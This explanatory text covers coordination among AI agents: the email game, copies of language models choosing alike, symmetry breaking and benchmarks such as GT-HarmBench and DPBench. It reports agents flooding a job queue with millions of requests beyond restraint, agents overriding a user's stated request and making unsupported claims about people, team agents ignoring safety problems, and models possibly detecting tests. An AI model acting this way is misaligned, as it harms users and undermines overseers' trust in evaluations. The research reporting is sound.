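Agents that would keep their word can still fail to coordinate if messages get lost. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed with his electronic mail game that even a tiny chance of loss can prevent coordination. His argument can be adapted to the safety check.

On most days, the firms' data is clean and the check is unnecessary, so an agent gets 3 if it skips the check and 0 if it runs it, whatever its partner does. On other days, the data has a fault and the usual payoffs apply, so each agent gets 4 if both run the check. Only the haulage firm's agent can detect a fault. When it does, its machine automatically sends a report, the warehouse's machine confirms receipt, the haulage firm's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on. The channel loses each message with probability ε, and the exchange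 stops at the first loss. Each agent then sees how many messages it has received and makes its choice.

1. On a clean day, the haulage agent skips the check.
2. If the warehouse's agent receives nothing, the day is almost certainly clean, so it also skips.
3. Suppose the haulage agent reports a fault and gets no reply. Either the channel lost the report, which has probability ε, or the report arrived and the channel lost the confirmation, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that no reply came, the probability that the channel lost the report is ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε), or 1/(2 − ε). This is more than one half. If the report was lost, the warehouse's agent skips, by step 2. The haulage agent is therefore less than 50% confident that its partner will run the check. It would have to be 75% confident, so it skips.
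4. Suppose the warehouse's agent receives the report and confirms it, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, it thinks the channel lost its confirmation with probability 1/(2 − ε). If so, the haulage agent is in the position described in step 3 and skips. The warehouse's agent therefore skips too.
5. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has received two messages, three messages or any larger number.

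The agents therefore never run the check, just as if they had no channel. If ε is 1%, the machines send 100 messages on average, including the one that is lost. On 98% of faulty days, both agents know about the fault and the haulage agent knows that its partner knows. A better channel would not help, because 1/(2 − ε) is above one half for any ε above zero.

Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. The warehouse's agent learns of the fault from the report, the haulage agent learns from the confirmation that its partner knows, and the warehouse's agent learns from the next message that the haulage agent knows this. Common knowledge requires every level, and no finite exchange of messages can provide them all. A public announcement that both agents see each other receive would provide them all at once.

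The lack of common knowledge is harmful here because running the check is risky. If skipping were worth 1 instead of 3, an agent would need to be only 25% confident that its partner would run the check. The haulage agent could then run it even without a reply, and the argument would fail at step 3. The argument fails whenever skipping is worth less than about 2, the same threshold as when the agents had slightly different estimates of the payoffs.

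*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. It may also hold when agents choose whether to send messages.

### Agents that stop reasoning early

The usual objection is that real agents do not reason through endless levels, and that someone who had received a dozen confirmations would regard the matter as settled. Suppose that on a faulty day each agent runs the check if it has received at least one message. If ε is 1%, both run it on 98% of those days. The average payoff is then 3.98 for the haulage agent and 3.95 for the warehouse's agent, compared with 3 for agents that follow the argument.

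The rule has one weak point, because the warehouse's agent would do better to skip when it gets no answer to its first confirmation. If the haulage agent expects this, it has a reason to demand one more message before it runs the check, and the same reasoning then repeats. But agents that follow this reasoning for only a few levels lose little, because they fail to coordinate only on the rare days when the exchange breaks off early. Coordination collapses only if both agents reason through every level and expect the same of each other. The language models in the coordination experiments showed little sign of such reasoning, since much of their success came from favouring the same options.

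The electronic mail game is therefore doubtful as a prediction of behaviour, but it helps in designing channels. Confirmations cause the trouble, because an agent that expects one treats silence as evidence that its own message was lost. Suppose the haulage agent sends a single report and neither agent expects a reply. With ε at 1%, the haulage agent is 99% confident that the report arrived. If the warehouse's agent runs the check on receiving a report, running the check is worth 3.96 to the haulage agent, so both can run it in equilibrium.

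*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* proposes a mediator that informs both players in the same way. The players can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, and the payoffs determine how rarely. In the safety check, suppose a monitoring service reports each fault to both agents separately. An agent that receives a report knows there is a probability of 1 − ε that its partner received one too, so both can run the check as long as ε, the share of messages the service loses, is at most one quarter. The paper concludes that the design of the exchange matters more than how many levels of knowledge the agents have.

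### Messages that agents read too late

A message can also be delivered without affecting the decision. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found this in one of four simulated workplaces where several users' agents shared a scarce resource. In each workplace, they compared a coordinator (one agent serving every user) with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Most of the teams could exchange messages, but "silent" teams could not. The study covered 77 scenarios and five recent models, though it did not test every model in every workplace.

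The late messages occurred when personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In one scenario, four colleagues share a food order with a $92 limit. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease. In his notes, he asks his agent not to spend the team's budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes, because two plain gluten-free sides are enough for him. An order that meets this request costs $91.90. His agent has to tell the others, and only the agent that created the order can submit it.

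The coordinator fulfilled requests of this kind about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the orders and bookings that teams completed, the agent that submitted them had either made the request itself or been sent it by another agent. But the request was in that agent's input at the time of submission in only 47–67% of them. New messages reached an agent only when it was idle, so an agent could finish placing an order without seeing a message sent in the meantime. Teams fulfilled the request in 56–68% of cases when it was in the submitting agent's input and in 19–36% when it was not.

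Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a rule that blocked an agent from submitting while it had unread messages. They also reran the same episodes without the rule, because some failed episodes succeed on a second attempt by luck.

| Condition for the rerun | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a designated lead may submit | 47.4% | 29.4% |
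| No submission while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from every agent with items in the order | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The rule rescued about 30 more episodes in every 100 than an unchanged rerun did. Choosing a lead made almost no difference, presumably because a lead can also submit before reading its messages. The rule would not help with a lost message, since that message would not be among the agent's unread messages.

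Agents that had read the request still ignored it in about a third of cases or more. In 65–77% of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order in a way that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. A language model identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. They also did not establish that either behaviour caused the teams' poor results.

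### When more talk does not help

The value of a communication channel, measured by comparison with silent teams, varied greatly. When agents for up to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget, silent teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible result, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and the coordinator achieved 64%. Each agent knew which of its own user's jobs mattered most but had to find out about everyone else's.

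In a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients and rebook the people they displaced, silent teams did at least as well as talking teams with four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded with 81% of urgent patients and talking teams with 70%. The silent agents still shared a calendar and patient notes. A shared record can evidently replace direct messages when it contains what the agents need to know.

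Missing information was not the main reason Opus 5 teams failed urgent patients either. In 80% of the failures where a patient's details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment. Extra instructions, including to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers, raised the talking teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without these instructions.

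In the computing budget scenarios, agents in teams that could talk also often failed to act at all. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent helped at every team size. With a lead and an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues think that without a lead, no agent took responsibility for prioritizing across the whole budget.

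*Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) found a similar problem in teams of agents that shared a task, such as building software for sepsis triage or writing consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as somebody else's responsibility. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably restore the single agents' standard. Making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety did, and so did having a coordinator publish safety requirements.

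## Identical AI copies choosing at the same time

Agents that cannot exchange messages, or that read them too late, may still make the same choice if they are copies of one model. Copies that receive the same prompt run the same computation on it, so they tend to give the same answer. Each copy's choice is then good evidence of what the others will choose, which is rarely true of strangers. This helps when the agents should choose the same thing, but causes trouble when they should choose differently.

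Copies of the same model can make very similar choices. When Anthropic observed 30 such agents start building a computer game at the same moment, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen any name. Two of these agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic points out that when one copy makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

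The other 12 agents did not choose that name, so the resemblance is imperfect. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and copies become less alike once they have different users, notes or roles. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, but still less than people.

### The argument for cooperating with a copy

The argument for defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma assumed that neither agent's choice influences the other's or gives any sign of it. With copies, neither choice influences the other, but each is a very good sign of it. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that this is enough to make cooperation rational. He called people who reason in this way, and who expect the others to do so too, superrational. His argument runs as follows:

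1. The players face the same situation and decide by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning supports one answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two children in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39.
3. Either all the players will cooperate, then, or all will defect.
4. With two players, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
5. Reasoning therefore supports cooperating.

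The argument does not require any hidden influence between the players. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what the other child has probably written, without affecting the other child's answer. Randomizing doesn't help superrational players. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 1.

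Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends, using the same payoffs in dollars. Each sent him a single choice, which he played against the choices of the other 19. They would have earned $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Some cooperated for personal reasons, such as not wanting to appear in print as a defector.

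Similarity can also prevent cooperation. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, each of 20 people gets $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses it, those who pressed get $100 each and the rest get nothing. This is a stag hunt with many players, and refraining is worthwhile only if each of the others is at least 89% likely to refrain. Suppose a player feels a 15% inclination to press and assumes that the others feel the same. The chance that all 19 others refrain is then under 5%, which makes refraining worth about $46, so the player presses. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". A copy has more reason than a stranger to assume that the others share its hesitation.

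### The causal reply

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that defecting is rational however alike the players are, even if they are certain to make the same choice. He argued that a player's choice does not affect what the other does, and that defecting gives a player a better outcome whether the other cooperates or defects.

Lewis's title refers to a puzzle in which a person may take or leave a thousand dollars. They also get a million if a reliable process predicts that they will leave the thousand. Nothing they do now can affect that prediction. Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is the same problem. One way to predict a person's choice is to see what a replica of them does in the same situation, and the other player is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

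Both sides can agree that copies will probably choose alike and that neither choice causes the other. They disagree about whether this non-causal link should count when an agent values its options. Suppose an agent thinks its copy will match its choice with probability *r*. If the link counts, cooperating is worth 3*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If only the effects of a choice count, defecting is better for every value of *r*, even 1. In Lewis's own version, the temptation is so small compared with the million that the two views conflict once the match is more than 50.05% reliable.

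In a later form of the puzzle, the *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent and its twin decide in separate rooms, knowing that they reason in the same way. Two copies of a language model fit this description better than any two people. Fourny (2017) formally defined superrationality for symmetric games and showed that its solutions meet two standards other theorists had set for players who assume their choices are linked.

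Someone who accepts Hofstadter's argument need not apply it to strangers. In an online discussion, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, one contributor would cooperate with copies but defect against traditional game theorists, who would not reason the same way. In a mixed group, the contributor would estimate how many others reason reflexively and choose as if deciding only for that block. In Hofstadter's game, if everyone outside the block defects, a member needs at least seven like-minded partners for cooperation to earn more than defection. With seven, cooperating earns 7 × $3 = $21, while defecting earns $1 from each of the 19 others, or $19. With six, cooperating earns only $18.

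### When copies have to differ

In the server game described earlier, two agents succeed only if they send their jobs to different servers. Two deterministic copies with identical inputs always choose the same server. More reasoning does not help, because if one copy concludes that it should use server B, the other does too.

If two copies each flip a separate coin to choose between two servers, they collide half of the time. Biased coins make collisions more likely, because copies that each pick server A with probability *p* choose different servers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. The copies also need different seeds, the starting values from which computers generate random numbers, because two copies with the same seed get the same result from every flip.

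Using a known difference between the copies avoids collisions more reliably than choosing at random. If the copies are numbered 1 and 2, a rule that odd numbers use server A and even numbers use server B prevents every collision. Both copies can run the same program, since it reads a different number in each.

Larger groups face the same problem when they share a channel that can carry only one message at a time. Suppose each of *n* agents tries to send with probability *p*. A particular agent gets through if it tries and the other *n* − 1 stay silent, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* agents could be the one that gets through, so the probability that exactly one does is

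*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1).

The slope of this expression is *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−2)(1 − *np*), which is zero when *p* = 1/*n*. At that point, thirty agents have a 37% chance of success. The chance falls only slightly as the group grows and stays above 1/*e*, about 36.8%.

| Each of 30 agents tries with probability | Nobody tries | Exactly one tries | Several collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
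| 10% | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| 3.3% (1/30) | 36% | 37% | 26% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% | 4% |

Hofstadter reached the same formula through the Platonia dilemma. Twenty people learn that one of them can win a billion dollars by sending a telegram, as long as nobody else sends one. In his solution, each person rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only if one chosen number comes up. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each person's chance is just under 2%.

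Rivals have a reason to break this rule. If the others follow the die, a person who sends a telegram whatever they roll raises their chance of winning from 2% to 38%, but if everyone does this, nobody wins. Team-mates who only want some message to get through gain nothing by breaking the rule. If 29 of thirty agents each try with probability 1/30, the chance that a message gets through is 37% whether the thirtieth tries or stays silent.

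### Backing off after a collision

Feedback lets agents improve on a 37% chance of success. Suppose every agent learns after each attempt whether none, one or several agents tried to send, and stops once it has got through. If thirty agents know how many they are, each can try with probability 1/30 until one succeeds, then the remaining 29 can each try with probability 1/29, and so on. On average, all thirty get through in about 76 attempts.

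Agents that don't know how many others there are can find a suitable probability by trial. They might all try at first, then halve their probability of trying after every collision and double it after every silence. If thirty agents collide five times in a row, each tries next with probability 1/32, which gives a 37% chance that exactly one tries. Each agent has to draw its own random numbers for this to work, because copies that all wait exactly one second after a collision will collide again.

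Backing off also requires restraint, which agents can lack. Anthropic gave agents job queues to manage on a system with limited capacity. Agents with no other way to coordinate soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Anthropic treats this as a failure of conformity because all the agents made the same decision. But each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, like the rivals in the telegram game. If asking more often improves an agent's chances, agents built on different models might well have flooded the queue too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and motives and on how readily the model collaborates.

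Instructions that partly divide up the work can be worse than none. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list duplicated work among the risks of poor role allocation. In their experiments, agents did well when their assignments were clear, and also when the assignments were so vague that the agents had to adapt. They did worst in between, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles.

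In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested several ways of breaking symmetry in the dining philosophers problem from computing. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. When copies of a model acted simultaneously, between 25% and 90% of episodes ended in this deadlock, depending on the model. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13% of episodes. They then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

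| Condition | Episodes with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Instruction to reason about what the others will do | 5% |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at random | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered agents left | 0% |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

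Each 0% comes from 20 episodes, so the true rate could be as high as 16%. Both the random waits and the numbering rule prevented deadlock, but agents ate almost three times as often with the numbering rule. Letting the agents remember earlier turns made no detectable difference. However, the study counted any moment of gridlock as a deadlock, even though the agents could have put their forks down on the next turn, so feedback could still help agents back off.

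### A shared coin

Agents can also link their random choices on purpose. In the game of chicken over the booking system, agents that randomize independently corrupt the records 4/9 of the time and get an average payoff of 5/3 each.

Suppose instead that both agents can see the same coin flip. On heads the haulage firm's agent deploys and the warehouse's agent waits, and on tails they swap roles. They never corrupt the records, and each averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Neither gains by departing from this plan, because the agent that should wait gets 1 by waiting and would get 0 by deploying, and the agent that should deploy gets 5 by deploying and would get 3 by waiting.

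This is a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann published in 1974. A random device recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

A device that gives each agent its recommendation privately can tell both to wait in up to one case in five. An agent told to wait doesn't know whether the other will also wait, and the risk that the other will deploy is high enough to keep it from deploying. A public coin couldn't achieve this, because each agent would know that the other was about to wait and would deploy.

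The device can be as simple as the last digit of some public record, or the agents could rely on a trusted mediator, which researchers have also tried with language models. A shared signal makes the copies' choices depend on each other, but the rule must also identify each copy by a label or role if they are to act differently. If two copies both read "on heads, deploy", they will both deploy and corrupt the records every time the coin lands heads.

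### What copies of language models do

Copies of the same model have the same leanings, which work somewhat like a shared signal that nobody has to send. Sinishaw and colleagues tested how much this helps by having 13 models play about 53,000 one-shot games with copies of themselves, including the stag hunts described earlier. The two-player games had two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a model that always favours the first option would not appear to coordinate. As before, a score of 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

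The two frontier models did well in most of the seven types of game. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were much less consistent. Gemma 3 12B scored at least 0.7 in the stag hunt and the two-player public goods game, where the best result requires both players to do the same thing. But it and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where the players must do different things.

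In the server game, a score of 0 on this scale means the copies collide as often as they would by flipping separate coins, and −1 means they always collide, so −0.5 would mean they collide three times out of four. Because the copies submitted probabilities rather than a single choice, a model could have scored 0 in such a game by giving both servers equal odds.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of an outside signal or player number that could break the tie. However, they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts showed those labels, the frontier models may have used them to take different roles, which would explain how they succeeded where identical reasoning should fail. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict performance.

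Teams of two or three copies had similar trouble dividing up roles. In the "best shot" game, only the highest effort counts and each agent's effort reduces its own payoff, so ideally only one agent works. No open-weight model scored above 0. In the congestion game, where agents should spread out, two models scored around 0.5 with two actions to choose from, while most of the others scored below 0. With three actions, all of them scored below 0.

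In the prisoner's dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. With the payoffs used here, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a combined payoff of 4, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The copies cooperated a good deal in a game where Tewolde and colleagues found that models consistently defect. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run a version in which the models had no information about their partner, so it is unclear whether this cooperation reflects superrationality. Some models also cooperate with partners that are not copies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, both with copies of themselves and with each other. When one of them met a small model that defected, both ended up defecting.

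*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model learns that its partner is a copy. In the game, one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner has to guess which. A right guess adds 10 to the pair's total and a wrong one subtracts 10. The first agent can signal by turning a light on or off, which doesn't change the total, or remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal, which subtracts 5. The partner can also decline to guess. If the agents haven't agreed on what the light means, removing the wall is the better choice because it guarantees a total of 5.

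Copies could in principle do better. If a model always took "light on" to mean "cat", two copies could use the light and earn 10. Gemini 3 Pro did this successfully. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% once it was told that its partner was an identical instance. It behaved as though the copies shared a convention, but it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

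### Agents trained separately

Agents from different developers may not reason alike. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that work well with new partners without first agreeing on a strategy or practising together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what training method independent designers should adopt if they know only that their agents will have to cooperate.

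Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with itself. Hu and colleagues show the weakness of this method with a game in which two players get a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with itself. Another such agent may settle on a different one, and two agents that pick among the nine at random score 0.11 on average. If both agents instead look for the lever whose reward is unique, they will both pull the tenth and score 0.9.

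Their method, other-play, trains agents to look for such options. In each practice round, the software gives each agent its own random relabelling of everything that can be relabelled without changing the game. An agent can't learn to pull "lever three", because its partner's lever three may be a different lever. Hu and colleagues proved that if the options have no shared labels, no method that all the designers could adopt gives a higher payoff than other-play, and no designer gains by abandoning other-play alone. Aharon and colleagues show that the same reasoning can produce a focal point when symmetry leaves a single option without an equivalent.

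Other-play cannot distinguish between interchangeable options, such as the two servers in the server game, so it does no better than a coin flip there. Even agents that agree to use other-play may fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that other-play does not settle the problem Goyal and Janssen raised, because in a two-round lever game, repeating a successful choice and switching away from it are both optimal. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents use what they are both attending to as a signal when several options remain symmetric.

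Language models read a description of the game in words, which can help them agree but can also give them incompatible ideas of which choice is natural. In one episode of the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro took the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Models that wrote strategies as code often relied on alphabetical order, which depends on the language. In English, "cat" comes before "dog", but in German the word for dog, "Hund", comes before the word for cat, "Katze".

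Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers give their agents a short shared text of general principles, such as not relying on a convention that could just as well be reversed. With this text, the models they tested consistently removed the wall. It lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate in five of nine games and Grok 4.1 Fast's in six. But in games that gave agents time to establish a convention, the text made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

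Newer models have overtaken some of these results. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave coding agents up to two hours to write a strategy as a program, test it against itself and revise it. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners must establish a convention as they play, agents trained by self-play averaged 145 points with their training partner and −81 with one from a separate training run. Other-play agents averaged 121 and −3. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172, so their scores barely fell with an unfamiliar partner.

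Programs written by different models also worked well together, and the best pairing was Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Memory of the game is unlikely to fully explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens. In the card game Hanabi, the programs scored below the best specialised methods. All these games last many steps, so partners can watch and adjust to each other, which two agents cannot do when they must choose a server once, at the same moment.

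The result also depended on the researchers' instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told the coding agents to maximize their score with copies of their own program, stronger models scored higher with those copies but lost more points when they met programs from separate runs.

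## Experiments comparing single rounds, repetition and outside enforcement

In theory, self-interested agents will defect in a single prisoner's dilemma but can cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. Researchers have tested whether language models behave this way, as well as arrangements that can support cooperation without a later round, such as an enforced contract. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models in one-shot scenarios, and Tewolde and colleagues compared one-shot play with repetition and several substitutes for it.

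### High-stakes decisions made once

Each scenario in *GT-HarmBench* is a first-person story about two parties who must decide at the same time. In one, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals. Each can explain every risk to patients and recruit slowly, or cut corners and please the sponsor. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does best by cutting corners while the other is careful, but both do worse if both cut corners than if neither does. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and rejected about 15% of its own drafts as unrealistic or as a poor fit for the intended game. Two people then sorted 30 of the remaining stories by game without seeing the payoffs, and they agreed on 26.

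A model reads the story from one party's side and recommends an action. In self-play, the same model also recommends an action for the other party, in a separate query told from that party's side. A pair of answers succeeds if it gives the highest total payoff. The models succeeded in 61% of scenarios.

| Game | What makes it hard | Scenarios | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each party gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
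| Battle of the sexes | The parties want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| Stag hunt | The better option is risky | 317 | 57% |
| Chicken | Each party wants the other to yield | 379 | 77% |
| Coordination | The parties must match on one of two equally good options | 180 | 80% |
| No conflict | Nothing (a check that models follow the stories) | 28 | Over 99% |

The stag hunt figure covers two kinds of failure. In 19% of the stag hunts, both answers were the safe option. In another 24%, the two answers did not match or the model gave no usable answer. A model can fail to match itself because it reads a different version of the story each time and chooses its words partly at random.

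The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Capability does not explain the gap, since the rate was 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Chance does not explain it either, because when Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on 278 scenarios, 92% of the outcomes matched the model's most common outcome for that scenario.

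The result for chicken is the least certain because it depends on the exact payoffs. In about a third of the chicken scenarios, the total payoff is the same whether both parties yield or only one does, as in the booking example. The researchers redrew the payoffs many times while preserving each party's ranking of the outcomes. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67% of the draws for chicken, but never for the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes or the coordination game.

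Agents will often meet agents built on other models. Since neither query reveals anything about the other decision-maker, the researchers could pair answers from different models without running new tests. Success fell from 63% in self-play to 57% in these mixed pairs. (The self-play figure is slightly higher than before because this comparison leaves out unusable answers.)

The most cooperative models lost the most when paired with different models instead of copies of themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 21 points overall and 44 in the prisoner's dilemma, where it no longer had an equally cooperative partner, while Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4. Mixing models helped only in the battle of the sexes, by 6 points, because a model that keeps choosing its own preferred option can coordinate with one that gives way, but not with a copy of itself.

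### How wording and order change the choice

Stating the payoffs as numbers in the stories lowered success in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by an average of 10.6 points. Most of the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models lost between 15 and 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o barely changed.

In the next test, the models saw no story, only a table of payoffs for actions called A and B. Both sides defected in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. For Claude Opus 4.5, mutual cooperation fell from 98% of these games to none.

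In the stag hunt, removing the stories helped some models and hurt others. Opus 4.5 improved from 70% to 90%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84% to 22%. With the stories, Opus 4.5 did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Based on incentives alone, one would expect the reverse, because a player can gain by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma but not by letting down a trusted partner in the stag hunt.

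A likely explanation is that the cooperative choice in the prisoner's dilemma stories is often also the ethical one. A model that refuses to pressure patients doesn't need to predict what the other psychiatrist will do. An analysis of four models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Arguments about maximizing one's own payoff were 27 points more common in failures than in successes, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common in successes. These are only correlations, and a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice.

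The order of the options also affects how often models coordinate. In the coordination game with stated payoffs, the models matched about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Shuffling the options lowered the match rate by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o fell to 52%, so it had apparently been relying on the order. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by only 3 to 6 points. Agents from different companies may well receive the same options in different orders, so the scores with shuffled options are the safer guide to how they would perform.

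### Why the one-shot results seem to conflict

Tewolde and colleagues found far less cooperation in single rounds. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they count as two models. The six models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
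- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner. The partner decides whether to share the returns, without seeing the investor's choice.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both down to 2.
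- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can keep one point or contribute it to a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally, so a player gets back only half of what it contributes.

Scores are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In single rounds, the average score was 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected.

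Some of the same models cooperated readily in *GT-HarmBench*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and GPT-5.2 in 59%. The results differ because Tewolde and colleagues instead gave the models numerical payoffs, actions with labels such as "A0" and "A1", and an instruction to maximize their own total points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from *GT-HarmBench* and showed only the payoffs, neither model ever cooperated on both sides, so the two studies agree when their tasks are similar.

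The argument for defecting in a single round assumes that the payoffs include everything the agent cares about. This is nearly true when the agent is told to maximize points. It is doubtful in the stories, because a model may care about the patients as well as the psychiatrist whose decision it is making. If so, the model is not playing the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers intended. A purchasing agent with orders to minimize costs is probably closer to the agent maximizing points, and an agent that advises a hospital is closer to the model in the stories.

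In both studies, the stakes exist only in the prompt. The models in *GT-HarmBench* give advice on imaginary decisions, and they might choose differently if they realised this. The researchers had another model search 2,666 records of the models' reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and it flagged nine. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, and the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning for five of the ten models checked.

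### How the alternatives to a single round work

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in five ways. Every version still allowed the models to defect.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. That chance is well above the 50% that grim strategies need to sustain cooperation with these prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

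With reputation, the agents change partners every round but can see what their new partner did in recent rounds, so an agent that defects can lose the cooperation of strangers. The simpler of the two reputation systems shows only the partner's own recent games. The fuller one also shows the earlier games of the partner's opponents. In theory, this extra detail is valuable because a partner that defected in its last game may have done so to punish a habitual defector, which is no reason to avoid it. The simpler record does not show whether that opponent had defected before.

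A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that hands over its decision. Suppose the two companies with a shared database appoint a mediator with a public rule. If both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that agent. When its partner delegates, an agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone, because the mediator then defects against it. Delegating is therefore the best reply to a partner that delegates. If the partner acts alone, delegating does no worse than defecting, because the mediator defects for the agent.

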